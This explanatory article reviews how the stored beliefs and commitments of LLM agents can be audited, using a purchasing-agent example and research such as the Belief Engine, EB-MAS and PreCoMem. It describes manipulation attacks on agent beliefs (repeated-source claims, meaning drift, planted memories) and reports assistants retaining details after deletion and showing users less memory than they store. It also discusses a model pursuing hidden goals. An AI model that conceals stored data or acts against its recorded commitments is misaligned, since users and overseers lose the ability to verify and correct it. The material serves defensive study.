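# Auditing the Stored Beliefs and Commitments of LLM Agents

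## What an agent's belief store holds and what an audit must establish

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model chooses actions and uses tools over many steps. The model itself retains nothing between tasks, so builders add a memory outside its weights to store what the agent treats as true and what it has committed to do. This memory is the agent's belief store, and each entry is a belief record.

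Stored notes can affect what an agent does long after anyone last looked at them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, gives examples: a stored preference can set the defaults for a tool call, and a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in the search. The survey found that researchers had worked more on accumulating and retrieving such material than on governing or withdrawing it. An audit here means an inspection in which someone other than the agent tests a stated claim about it, such as "this agent will not buy from suppliers without a valid safety certificate", using a procedure that could show the claim to be false.

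Suppose a purchasing agent at a manufacturing firm watches stock levels, compares suppliers and places orders. On 3 March a compliance manager writes to tell it that Norden, a valve supplier, has let its safety certificate lapse and that orders should wait. The agent stores one sentence: "Do not order from Norden until its safety certificate is renewed". In late April valves run low, and the agent has to pick a supplier.

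### How a record enters the store and reaches an action

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides the life of a memory into three operations on the whole store, M. Formation, F(M, φ), extracts candidate records from the material φ that the agent's work generates (messages, tool outputs, half-finished plans). Evolution, E, merges the candidates into the store and may combine duplicates, settle conflicts or discard records that seem useless. Retrieval, m = R(M, o, Q), selects a small part m of the store based on the current observation o and the task Q. The model then chooses its action, a = π(o, m, Q), where the agent's policy π is the rule that maps these inputs to an action.

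The source's wording already changes when a belief is formed. In an example from the documentation of Mem0, a memory layer between an application and its model, a user types "Let's use Postgres for this project" and the stored memory is "Project decision: use Postgres". By default, Mem0 keeps these extracts and not the transcript. The Norden sentence is also a model's paraphrase of an email, and the phrase "until its safety certificate is renewed" may be more definite than anything the manager wrote.

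Builders differ most over evolution. Suppose the agent receives a message in May that Norden has renewed its certificate. In the design described in *Mem0* (2025), the software fetches the stored memories most similar to the new fact, and the language model chooses whether to add, update, delete or leave alone. It might well delete the ban. Mem0's present documentation describes an automatic path that only adds, so the ban and the news of the renewal would both stay in the store until the application explicitly removed one. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a service that marks the older of two facts or instructions on the same topic as superseded, keeps it in the history, and returns the newer one in searches. An inspector who opened the three stores in June would find a different record of the same events in each.

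The formula for the action contains m, what the agent retrieves at a given moment, and not M, the global repository. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction. A record that is not retrieved at a given step has no influence on that step, even if it is clearly stated in the store. Some systems retrieve only once, at the start of a task, so timing matters too. If the task in April begins as "restock the valve shelf", the query does not contain the name Norden.

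### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Most retrieval of this kind relies on embeddings. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, a vector, that an encoder model computes from a piece of text, so that texts on similar matters get nearby vectors. The two newer models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* produce lists of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default. The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

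cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

This example shows the arithmetic with three invented numbers per text. The Norden record has the vector (4, 3, 0), the query "Which supplier should get the valve order?" has (3, 4, 0), and a note that the office closes early on Fridays has (0, 7, 24). For the query and the Norden record, the products add up to 12 + 12 + 0 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For the query and the Friday note, the similarity is 28/(5 × 25) = 0.224, an angle of about 77 degrees. A search for the single closest record therefore returns the Norden record, which contains the ban. OpenAI scales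 its vectors to length 1 beforehand, so (4, 3, 0) would become (0.8, 0.6, 0) and calculating the similarity would take only multiplication and addition.

The score measures relatedness rather than agreement, so a record that reads "Norden is approved for all orders" could lie just as close to the query as the ban does. Some rankings also use factors other than similarity. The typical design in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines similarity with a decay over time, so that recent and important entries come first, and evicts the least recently used entries once the store is full. Under this design, the manager's ban from March would tend to rank lower in April than in the week it was sent.

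### Four kinds of store

Some stores hold only text. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude issues commands to view, create, edit, rename or delete plain files in a directory, and the developer's application carries them out. An inspector can read the same files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also loads text at the start of every conversation: instructions that people have written and notes that the model has made from their corrections.

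More often a store holds text with a vector index. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this the most common pattern, and each record in its version holds the text, its embedding, a timestamp, an importance score, a count of how often the agent has used the entry, tags and a source. Mem0 keeps the facts and their metadata in an ordinary SQL database, which counts as the "source of truth", and keeps the embeddings in a vector database for similarity search. In common vector-memory designs, then, the text is usually stored beside the vector or one lookup away, so an inspector with access to both can read the text without decoding the vector. The two may not match, however. According to *Adding Data*, a manual page for the widely used vector database Chroma, a developer who supplies both a text and an embedding gets both stored as they are. A newer text can therefore be stored with a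 vector computed from an older wording, and the agent will then search by the older wording but read the newer one.

Chroma also accepts embeddings without documents, with identifiers that point to text stored elsewhere, which makes sense for very large files. But an inspector who receives only the vector database, or who arrives after someone has deleted the outside text, has just lists of numbers and a few labels unless embedding inversion (reconstructing a text from its embedding) succeeds.

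Latent memory is memory that a system keeps as the model's own internal states or as learned vectors, with no text form. *The Latent Space* (2026) defines it as persistent knowledge in continuous vectors. An embedding in a vector database is used to look up a piece of text, whereas a latent memory goes straight into the model's computation and may never have existed as text. *LAMB* (2026) points out that written beliefs repeat the shared evidence for every rival hypothesis, so an agent with limited space must either drop evidence or settle on one hypothesis too soon. LAMB keeps the hypotheses in latent form on top of a common state, and each one takes up one extra input position. *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (2026) credits latent memory with preserving fine detail and keeping prompts short, but calls it "largely opaque and difficult to interpret". The survey by Hu and colleagues also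 counts knowledge in the model's weights as a form of memory, but that knowledge lies outside the belief store.

### Belief and commitment

Builders of these systems use "belief" to mean a proposition that the system keeps for use in later decisions, often with some mark of how well founded it is. They need not suppose that the agent has convictions, but they do want to separate belief from a log of events. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), memory covers what the agent has observed, and belief adds what remains possible about the things it has not observed. Agents with access to both consistently outperformed agents with memory alone. *Belief Memory* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a stored entry leaves out uncertainty. An agent whose calls to some service X keep timing out stores "API X failed" and permanently loses the possibility that X was only temporarily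 busy.

A second distinction separates writing something down from accepting it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, argue that "a memory write is not a belief commit". In their protocol each record carries its source with a weight for that source's authority, the writer's confidence, permissions, a period of validity and links to the records from which it derives, and it has to pass checks before the system treats it as settled. ("Commit" here is the database term for making a change final, and has nothing to do with promising.)

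A commitment is a position that others can hold the agent to. It may be a claim the agent stands by, which philosophers call a dialectical commitment, or an action it has undertaken, which they call a practical commitment. Formal theories also include the party to whom the agent owes the commitment. The Norden record mixes factual and practical content, since it presupposes that the certificate has lapsed and sets a course of action with a condition for ending it. Software often encourages this mixture. Tenure, the system in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026), creates a belief only if it can attach an instruction about how the belief should shape later responses.

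The difference shows when something changes. *HabitusMem* (2026), whose records consist of a claim, its evidence, its scope and its status, distinguishes a correction, a change of preference and a request to stop using a piece of information. Any of the three could end the ban on Norden. The manager may discover that the certificate never lapsed, which makes the stored fact false. The firm may decide to accept suppliers without certificates, which ends the undertaking even though the fact is still true. Or Norden's lawyers may demand that the firm stop relying on the information, even though it is true. A single probability that "the certificate has lapsed" could express only the correction. Commitments can also outlive their reasons. Ding and colleagues describe stale commitments, where an agent continues to act on an obligation after its preconditions have changed. They complain that most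 research tests whether an agent remembers a task and rarely tests whether a cancelled obligation stops driving its actions.

### Four questions for the inspector

Someone who wants to learn from the store whether the purchasing agent is committed to avoiding Norden has four things to establish:

1. Can a person read the record?
2. Can they find every record that bears on the matter?
3. Does evidence support the record, and can they trace its changes?
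4. Does the agent act on it?

A good answer to three of these does not secure the remaining one.

Suppose the agent keeps the ban as latent memory. A log records that the email of 3 March produced entry 212 and that the entry has not changed since. It also lists every other entry about Norden. The agent sends Norden no orders. But nobody can tell from entry 212 whether the ban ends with a new certificate or on a fixed date, so the inspector cannot refute the claim that the ban will lapse by itself in June.

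Now suppose every record is plain text. The inspector searches for "Norden" and finds the ban, which matches the manager's email and which the agent obeys. The store also holds the record "Supplier 4471: urgent orders under 500 euros may go ahead". Supplier 4471 is Norden, and this exception comes from the same manager and is followed just as reliably. The search misses it because it doesn't contain the name, so the inspector wrongly reports that the ban is total.

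An agent's own search can miss information that the agent has stored. *MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with five different memory systems. The agents helped 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden traits, and the researchers then tried to reconstruct the traits from what the agents had stored. The reconstruction scored about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the reader could see the whole store, and lower when the reader saw only the five entries that the system's own search returned. Comparing the two results helps an inspector tell whether an agent never stored something or stored it but did not retrieve it. With commercial products, the inspector may not get access to the whole store. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) gave invented personal details to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika and then questioned them. The memory that users can view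 showed on average about 20% less than the agents had stored, and all five still disclosed some details after the researchers had deleted everything.

A record can also be wrong even if it is legible, easy to find and faithfully obeyed. For example, the manager's email may have concerned a firm called Nordan, in which case the agent has spent two months turning away a supplier whose papers were in order. Li and colleagues describe the same pattern in customer support, where a faulty tool result enters a customer's profile and the profile remains a basis for a wrong refund after someone has corrected the source. Tracing changes to a record requires a separate mechanism. The replace command in Anthropic's memory tool swaps one string for another inside a file, so the earlier wording survives only if the application keeps versions or a log. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*,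 which announces a hosted service, lists audit logs among the service's features.

Finally, the agent may order from Norden even if the record is readable, complete and true. Retrieval may have left out the ban, or the model may have had it in context but not followed it. Anthropic's manual for Claude Code describes the agent's instruction files and notes as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that if two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. To be certain of blocking an action, developers must use a hook, which is code that runs before the tool call regardless of what the model decides.

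Good behaviour does not show that an agent is using its stored beliefs. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, an agent with no memory completed nearly every task. The purchasing agent, too, may avoid Norden only because Norden is expensive, in which case it will place an order when the price drops. Until then, it would score perfectly on belief-action consistency, which measures how often an agent takes the action that the attributed belief recommends. Its faithfulness to memory, the degree to which its behaviour depends causally on the stored record, would be zero.

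There are three views of what such an inspection can achieve. The first is that an agent's commitments can be audited if its beliefs are recorded explicitly and every change to them follows a stated rule. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) claims this for beliefs that it keeps outside the model. The second is that the record is not the agent's belief, because the agent's behavior depends on the model's internal states and dispositions, to which a stored sentence is at most one input. The third is that an inspector can check only public commitments, those the agent has made openly to someone who can hold it to them, and should ignore private beliefs.

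## The view that explicit belief records make commitments auditable

On 3 March the purchasing agent tells the compliance manager that it will hold all orders from Norden. On 28 April it tells a colleague that Norden looks fine for this order. The transcript contains both statements but nothing that connects them. The agent may have received proof of a new certificate, or five friendly emails from a Norden salesman. Its search may have missed the hold, or the firm may have switched to a newer model. An inspector would judge these cases very differently but could not tell from the two statements which one occurred.

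People who favour explicit belief records start from the problem that an agent's statements don't show why it changed or kept its position. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in simulated debates. An agent that sounds more moderate than before may have accepted evidence, but it may also have drifted from its assigned role, echoed its partner or fallen back on biases from its training. One that sounds stubborn may simply have had different material in its prompt. Asking the agent for its reasons does not reliably reveal the cause, because the plans and rationales it gives can be plausible justifications after the fact (*Verify Before You Commit*, 2026). Supporters therefore propose keeping the belief in software outside the model and changing it only by a published rule, so that an inspector can see the agent's position and which input moved it.

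The idea is older than today's agents. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) added a memory to a fixed question-answering model. Each entry, such as ("a poodle is a dog", T, 0.9), recorded a sentence, a true-or-false verdict and a strength. A solver looked for the verdicts that broke the fewest weighted rules (a dog has a tail, a bird is not a fish) while changing as few of the model's own answers as possible. The system also gave the model relevant entries along with new questions. The model wrongly answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but it answered no when the question included a reminder that a swallow is not a fish. Accuracy and consistency both rose without retraining. Kassner and colleagues took the entries to be the beliefs of the whole system, with the model as only one component.

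Later designs differ in the form of the record. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) requires a probability distribution over a finite list of possible states, and rejects keeping the record in the model's activations or in a free-text paragraph. Other designs store sentences with numbers attached.

### The Belief Engine

Yang and colleagues presented the Belief Engine at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In their debates an agent argues for or against one fixed proposition, and the software takes five steps for each message that comes in:

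1. Extract. A separate language model breaks the message into claims and marks each as for or against the proposition.
2. Judge. A scorer gives each claim a strength between 0 and 1, and the software looks for near-duplicates among the earlier claims.
3. Store. Each record holds the claim, its side, its strength, its source (an opening "seed" argument, the agent itself or its opponent) and a flag that marks it as active or archived.
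4. Update. A formula computes the agent's stance from the active records.
5. Generate. The debating model receives the stance as a written instruction, in one of ten grades, together with stored arguments from both sides and the recent dialogue, and writes its reply.

The formula has two parts:

L = Σ p ln(1 + s g)

S = 2σ(L) − 1, where σ(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The sum runs over the active records. The polarity p is +1 for a supporting argument and −1 for an opposing one, s is the argument's strength, and g is a weight that the researchers choose. Seed arguments have one weight, called anchoring, and later arguments have another, called uptake. L is the log-odds of the proposition (the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour), so 0 means even odds. The logistic function σ converts L to a number between 0 and 1, and the last step rescales that number to a stance S between −1 (full opposition)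 and +1 (full support).

Suppose the firm runs the engine on the proposition "Orders from Norden should wait". Two seed arguments support it: the certificate has lapsed (strength 0.8), and a faulty valve could injure someone (0.6). Both have weight 1. In April a planner objects that production will stop without valves (0.9), and later arguments have weight 0.5. Then

L = ln(1.8) + ln(1.6) − ln(1.45) = 0.588 + 0.470 − 0.372 ≈ 0.69

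and S ≈ 0.33, which is moderate support for waiting. Put in terms of odds, each supporting argument multiplies them by 1 + sg and each opposing one divides them by it, which gives 1.8 × 1.6 / 1.45, or nearly two to one. Without the planner's objection S would be 0.48, so the inspector can attribute the whole fall from 0.48 to 0.33 to one message. They can also see how much of it comes from the firm's own settings. With an uptake of 1 the same objection would have brought S down to about 0.2.

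The arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are judgements. If the extractor splits the planner's objection into two claims of strength 0.9 and both stay active, the odds drop to 1.37 and S to 0.16. Yang and colleagues tested the extractor on 100 single arguments. It found at least one claim in 97 of them, split 20 into several, and got the side right in 94 of the 97. The language model's strength scores barely correlated with human ratings of argument quality (0.089, where 1 would be a perfect match), while a classifier trained on similar data reached 0.720. An inspector can read and dispute these scores, which is more than a transcript allows, but the scores can still be wrong even though the rule is published.

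This design uses embeddings only to merge near-duplicate claims. The software compares each new claim by cosine similarity with the active claims on the same side. If the similarity to the nearest one is above a threshold, it keeps the stronger claim active and archives the other. In a controlled test, repeating a claim three or five times left the stance unchanged. When the engine picks arguments for the next reply, it ranks them by strength and allots places to the two sides in proportion to their active records. An inspector can therefore learn the stance without decoding a vector, but should still check the threshold, since each merge removes an argument from the sum. Yang and colleagues set it at 0.85 for human data but at 0.60 in some of the generated debates. At 0.60, which is an angle of 53 degrees, the software could well merge two different reasons on the same subject.

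The inspector also needs to know which version of the rule was running. An earlier implementation kept a running total and did not correct it when a stronger claim replaced a weaker one. Suppose the planner first makes the objection weakly (0.3) and then strongly (0.9). The active records give S = 0.33, but the running total would be 0.43. Yang and colleagues disclose this and warn that the final active records are not generally enough to reconstruct those older trajectories.

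Even with the right version, an auditor needs more than the final value. Yang and colleagues took the messages that 2,441 people had received in real discussions and looked for two different pairs of weights that would lead to the same final stance. They found such pairs for 958 people, and for 869 of them the two stances differed by at least 0.20 at some point before the end. An audit that compared only endpoints would miss the difference between a stubborn agent and an impressionable one, so the engine logs the whole path.

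### Tests of the engine

A stored stance is of little use unless the agent's replies reflect it. Yang and colleagues set S to 21 positions from −1 to +1 on each of ten propositions and had a model write three replies at each position. Another model, which saw the proposition and the reply but not S, judged how strongly each reply supported the proposition. Its ratings correlated with the assigned stance at 0.959. The slope was 0.928, so replies at the extremes were slightly milder than the assigned values. This is good evidence that the model follows the stance it is given. However, the prompt contained no stored arguments or earlier conversation that could compete with that stance, and the researchers have not tested whether human readers would perceive the same stance in the replies.

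The weights also had the effects their names suggest. In debates on compulsory voting against an opponent that always argued the other side, agents began at about +0.93. After 15 rounds, an agent built on GPT-4o-mini ended at +0.81 when uptake was 0.2 and at −0.49 when it was 1.0, the highest setting. At that setting, agents built on Qwen and Gemma moved further, to −0.96 and −0.99. These runs used the older running total.

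The comparison with ordinary prompting covered 150 debates on five topics. In each debate, two agents began at +0.75 and −0.75 and exchanged messages for 15 rounds. One baseline prompted each agent to reconsider its stance after every message, and another also gave the agents retrieved arguments. An outside model scored the agents' statements from all three conditions. The final gap between the two sides averaged 0.53 with the Belief Engine, 1.12 with prompting alone and 1.02 with retrieval, on a scale where 2 means opposite extremes. The gap varied widely by topic. On social media it was 0.17 with the engine and 1.45 with prompting, but on subsidies for journalism it was 0.81 and 1.02. With only five topics, a test that treats each topic as a single observation gives p = 0.0625 for each comparison.

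The gap measures how close the agents' expressed positions ended up, and nobody has shown that closer is better, so the smaller gap is not evidence of better auditing. For an auditor, the relevant design difference is that the prompted agents report a new numerical stance after each message, but no rule connects the message to the number.

Finally, Yang and colleagues tested whether the rule describes people. They used 2,495 records from DEBATE, a dataset in which participants privately stated an opinion, discussed the topic online in groups of four and privately stated their opinion again. The engine started from each person's first opinion, processed the messages they had received and predicted their last opinion. Its typical error (root-mean-square, on the scale from −1 to +1) was 0.466, slightly lower than the 0.489 obtained by assuming that nobody changes their mind.

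More than half of the participants, 1,379, did not change their opinions. The rule did much better on the 542 who moved in the direction of the arguments they had received, where the error fell from 0.718 to 0.395. For the 400 who moved against those arguments, it fell only from 0.737 to 0.662. But the researchers grouped people by how their opinions had changed, then fitted the weights to each group. The results therefore show that the rule can describe people who follow the evidence, but not that anyone could identify those people beforehand. This doesn't count against using the engine to audit artificial agents, because the rule produces an agent's stance. The record of that stance is therefore complete by construction, even if people reach their opinions in some other way.

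### An evidence check before each update

The Belief Engine records whatever changes an agent's beliefs. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) want software to reject some of those changes. Their proposal, the Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System (EB-MAS), also ties belief most closely to commitment, defining belief as "an engineering abstraction for evidence-based commitments that guide downstream action". They ask whether a deployed system can show what changed, on what evidence and from which source, and whether the change should persist or spread to other agents. They treat the question of whether a model literally believes a proposition as irrelevant.

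Each belief is a node in a graph and has five parts, b = (v, u, e, s, r):

- v is the strength of the belief
- u is the uncertainty about it
- e is the trace of evidence behind it
- s is the reliability of the source
- r is a vulnerability score, which estimates how open the belief is to manipulation.

When a message arrives, a language model proposes a change to a node and lists the evidence for it. The software then verifies the identifiers, signatures and dates, and traces the evidence back to its origins, so that five emails repeating one press release count as one source. It commits the change only after these checks, much as the MemTX protocol does.

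The check has a formula. The software combines verified support, reliability, independence and consistency into a quality score Q between 0 and 1. If Q is below a minimum, or the evidence cannot be resolved to a source, it does not commit the change. Otherwise it limits the size of the change to

B = η Q (1 − u)(1 − r′)

where η sets the scale and r′ measures pressure in the message itself, such as urgency, flattery or appeals to authority. Say that η = 1, that the uncertainty about the Norden ban is 0.5 and that both of the following messages pass the minimum. An urgent email from the salesman, with Q = 0.4 and r′ = 0.8, proposes to cut the strength of the ban by 0.6. The limit is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the ban hardly weakens. A signed entry from the certificate registry, with Q = 0.9 and r′ = 0, may cut it by 0.45. The factor (1 − u) is odd, though. It lets an uncertain belief move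 less than a firm one, whereas in ordinary Bayesian updating new evidence moves an uncertain belief more. The software can also quarantine a proposal, in which case the agent may neither act on it nor pass it on until someone has verified it. In every case the decision and its grounds go into the log.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype of EB-MAS in four-round runs. Attackers repeated claims from a common source, slowly shifted the meaning of a trusted claim, or built up a stronger commitment than the evidence supported. A GPT-4o-mini agent without the system accepted 74 of 240 harmful updates. A list of verified sources cut this to 24, a trained classifier to 20, and EB-MAS to none. EB-MAS also blocked none of the 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved. When the researchers switched off the checks for shared sources and accumulated commitment, the number of harmful updates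 accepted returned to 74. In this test, the reduction therefore came from checks that follow a belief over several rounds, and storing beliefs in five-field nodes was not enough by itself.

Other results were more mixed. On a benchmark of deceptive requests with images, 68% of the unprotected model's answers were unsafe, compared with 8% with EB-MAS, but EB-MAS also blocked 25 of 1,013 harmless cases. EB-MAS stopped all 400 attacks made through tools and planted memories, but so did a plain list of trusted tools. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary and have not yet tested EB-MAS against forged provenance or a corrupted registry.

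The definition has a gap in the purchasing agent's case, because none of its five parts records the condition that ends the ban or the person to whom the agent owes it. The Belief Engine's single number has the same limit, since S = 0.33 for "Orders from Norden should wait" doesn't show how long they should wait. Both designs are better suited to claims that an agent stands by than to acts it has promised.

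### A printed belief record

PreCoMem, a memory for chat assistants, shows what an inspector would actually have in front of them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, define a belief as a compact claim about the user, fit to act on, with a confidence weight that later evidence can raise or lower. They print part of a belief store from turn 210 of a test dialogue, just after an invented user called Mike has begun to lose interest in parties:

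| Type | Belief | Weight | Source turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Mike enjoys group social activities | 0.82 | D1:3, D1:5, D3:7 |
| Fact | Mike and Leo often organize KTV outings | 0.71 | D2:4, D4:2 |
| Hypothesis | Mike may be feeling socially fatigued | 0.38 | D21:6, D21:8 |

KTV is karaoke, and D21:6 is the sixth turn of the twenty-first session, in which Mike says he turned down an invitation. The inspector can look up that turn and judge whether it supports the hypothesis.

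The software changes the weights in one of three ways, based on how much a new message differs from what it has retrieved. If the message fits, the software raises the weights of the supported beliefs towards 1. If the message is ambiguous, the software writes a new hypothesis with a weight between 0.50 and 0.70. The hypothesis becomes a fact only if later support raises its weight to 0.80. If the message clearly contradicts a belief, the software multiplies that belief's weight by exp(−β x ζ), where x is the measured surprise, ζ is the severity of the contradiction and β is a constant set to 1. With x = 0.7 and ζ = 0.9, the weight of the belief that Mike loves company would fall from 0.82 to about 0.44, and the belief would remain in the store.

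Because the rules are public, a reader can infer some of a belief's history from its weight. A hypothesis about someone's mood starts between 0.50 and 0.59 and decays faster with every turn that brings no support. At the default settings, a weight of 0.38 is consistent only with three such turns, provided no other operation has changed it. The labels are easier to misread, because a fact never turns back into a hypothesis, however low its weight falls. A store can therefore contain a "fact" with a weight of 0.05 that the system has almost abandoned, and an inspector who searched for facts and ignored the weights would report it as a current belief.

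Zhong and colleagues say they can print such a snapshot at any turn without running the model again. However, the model that answers the user receives only the text of the top-ranked beliefs and the related dialogue, not the weights, which influence only the ranking. The weights still have a large effect on accuracy, which fell from 73.6% to 43.4% on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, when Zhong and colleagues set every weight to 1. But the model receives two beliefs with weights of 0.82 and 0.38 as plain sentences, and only the word "may" indicates that one of them is a guess.

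### The record and the model underneath

One objection is that these records describe a layer that engineers added. The model that writes the emails and places the orders may have quite different tendencies, and the inspector learns nothing about those from the records.

Yang and colleagues concede much of this. Researchers choose the rule and impose the stance on the generator, so the observed changes "largely reflect that rule by design". They claim to control and audit changes of stance, and treat how a language model updates any beliefs of its own as a separate question. On this reading, the correlation of 0.959 shows that a model follows an instruction about what to argue, not that it has come to hold the view.

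Defenders of this view reply that an inspector can audit the layer because the generator receives S but cannot alter it, so every later change in S has to go through the rule. For example, the inspector can test the claim "nothing the salesman wrote has weakened the agent's position on Norden" by rerunning the formula on the stored records and looking for a contribution from the salesman's messages. If there is one, the claim is false, whatever went on inside the model. The firm is also accountable for the weights and scorers it chose.

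Doubts about whether a model has stable beliefs can even count in favour of explicit belief records. Alqithami (2026), in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, considers it often unreasonable to assume that agents have stable, well-calibrated beliefs or to trust the probabilities they report, and his design requires neither. A router, a program that sits between the agents, stores the belief as a probability distribution over a fixed list of answers. A contract written in advance lists which kinds of validated evidence permit which changes, and the router files a certificate for each change it accepts on the basis of that evidence. Under a suitable contract, messages without such evidence cannot change the leading answer, however many agents send them. For Norden, a contract might require a signed result from the certificate registry before the ban could be lifted, regardless of how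 many emails arrived.

Alqithami also acknowledges that the router does not constrain a model's private reasoning, that a signature proves where a document came from but not that it is correct, and that a full set of certificates does not make the answers good. On 200 scientific claims, the system was right 53.0% of the time. The same procedure without a contract was right 49.0% of the time, a difference too small to be conclusive. A system that simply retrieved clean evidence was right 61.5% of the time.

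Philosophers have made a bolder reply, that in some agents the stored sentence is the belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, call such agents interpretable because their beliefs and desires are sentences in a file and the program determines what each sentence does. They grant that nobody can read the underlying neural network, but argue that we explain a person's conduct by citing beliefs and desires rather than neurons, and that we can do the same for an agent by reading its memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply this to a well-known experiment in which about 25 simulated villagers kept their memories as text.

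One villager's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program passed that sentence to the planning step with a summary of recent memories, and the agent invited every resident and asked what they would like to do. On this account, the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory stream that states it.

The argument works only if the inspector knows both the agent's code and its notes. A builder could design an agent to do the opposite of every stored instruction, and someone who read only its notes would get each commitment backwards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider the worry that the model inside the agent might develop its own goals. They answer that the model could pursue a long-term plan only by writing it into memory, where people could read it, and that it has no reason to mislead because nobody tells it that its answers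 drive an agent. This answer may hold for the simulated villagers, but it does not hold for an agent such as Claude Code, whose model calls its own tools and writes its own notes.

How far the record binds the agent therefore depends on how much the layer controls. The Belief Engine's generator receives the recent dialogue as well as the stance, so the salesman's latest email can sway a reply directly, even if the engine gives it a low score. The engine's tests also measured what agents said, whereas the manager cares about what the agent orders. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) uses an external belief mainly as a baseline for comparison with an agent's actions. The firm could make orders follow the record by adding a hook that checks it before each order, but this would work only because a program can enforce "may order" and "may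 not order". A commitment to prefer reliable suppliers would still depend on the model's judgement.

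## The view that the record is not the agent's belief

Suppose that on 28 April the purchasing agent orders 200 valves from Norden while the ban remains unchanged in its store. Anyone who equates the record with the belief must say that the agent believed the order should wait and placed it anyway. The second view allows a simpler account, in which the agent did not believe this when it placed the order, and the stored sentence shows only what the software wrote down in March. Similarly, a person's diary is good evidence of what they thought when they wrote it, but they may have changed their mind since, or may never have reread the page.

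Supporters of this view disagree about where to look for the belief. Some look at the internal states that produce the model's output. Others hold that the agent's beliefs are whichever ones best predict what it says and does, so an inspector should question the agent and watch its decisions. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein similarly divide the question of whether language models have beliefs into one about internal representations and one about dispositions to act. They focus on the representations and consider the evidence about dispositions inconclusive.

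### Stored memory and operative context

Even when an agent retrieves a record, other material in the model's context can outweigh it. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), an agent's beliefs may be spread across its explicit memory, the retrieved context, accumulated summaries and the model's parameters. This scattering creates new problems for the classical theory of belief revision, which describes how a rational agent should change its beliefs in response to new evidence.

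*Operative Contexts*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes stored memory from the "operative context", the information that actually guides an agent's behaviour. It warns of silent contextual misalignment, in which an agent acts on information that is outdated, uncertain or meant for another situation, without the user being able to see it. For example, an old summary might describe Norden as "our usual valve supplier", and the agent might rely on it in April without saying so. The paper proposes stress tests for whether an agent can revise conflicting records, keep a record within its scope, select the information a task requires and preserve uncertainty. It also argues that users should be able to inspect and contest the operative context itself.

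Developers already run into this problem. Participants in *MemoSync* (2026) could not see which stored items their agent was using in a given turn. They caught a wrong item during a task only if the agent mentioned it in a reply and it clashed with what they expected. Twelve of them wanted to view and edit the memory the agent was actually using.

Logging every retrieval, as a defender of explicit records could propose in reply, would show when the ban never reached the model, but not what effect the ban had when it did. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of whether memory makes agents too deferential to their users, reports that an outdated memory can affect an answer even when the agent recognises the newer one. A retrieval log would list both memories without showing which one prevailed.

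### Beliefs inside the model

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes explaining AI systems by their propositional attitudes, such as believing, desiring or intending a proposition (something that can be true or false). He thinks the explanation needs to identify the proposition and not only the concepts active in a network, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The explanation also needs to identify the attitude, since an agent might believe that Norden's certificate has lapsed, suppose it for the sake of argument, or be trying to bring it about.

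His central challenge to researchers is thought logging, which means building a second system that lists the first one's attitudes over time. In his miniature example, the log of a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence (degree of belief) 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. A log for the purchasing agent on 28 April might contain these entries:

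- Goal: restock the valve shelf by Friday.
- Judgement (credence 0.3): Norden's certificate has lapsed.
- Goal: order from Norden.
- Action: order 200 valves from Norden.

The logging system, not the agent, would write these lines. It would work them out from the computational facts about the agent, which for a neural network include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and perhaps from facts about its surroundings. Chalmers takes a possible format from David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how someone with complete physical knowledge of a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and wants. Each of Lewis's entries gives the attitude, its degree, the time, and a sentence that expresses the proposition in a given context. Chalmers would add links from each attitude to the earlier ones that helped to produce it ("reason logging") and, where possible, to the internal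 mechanisms responsible. An inspector could use these links to see whether the credence of 0.3 came from the salesman's emails.

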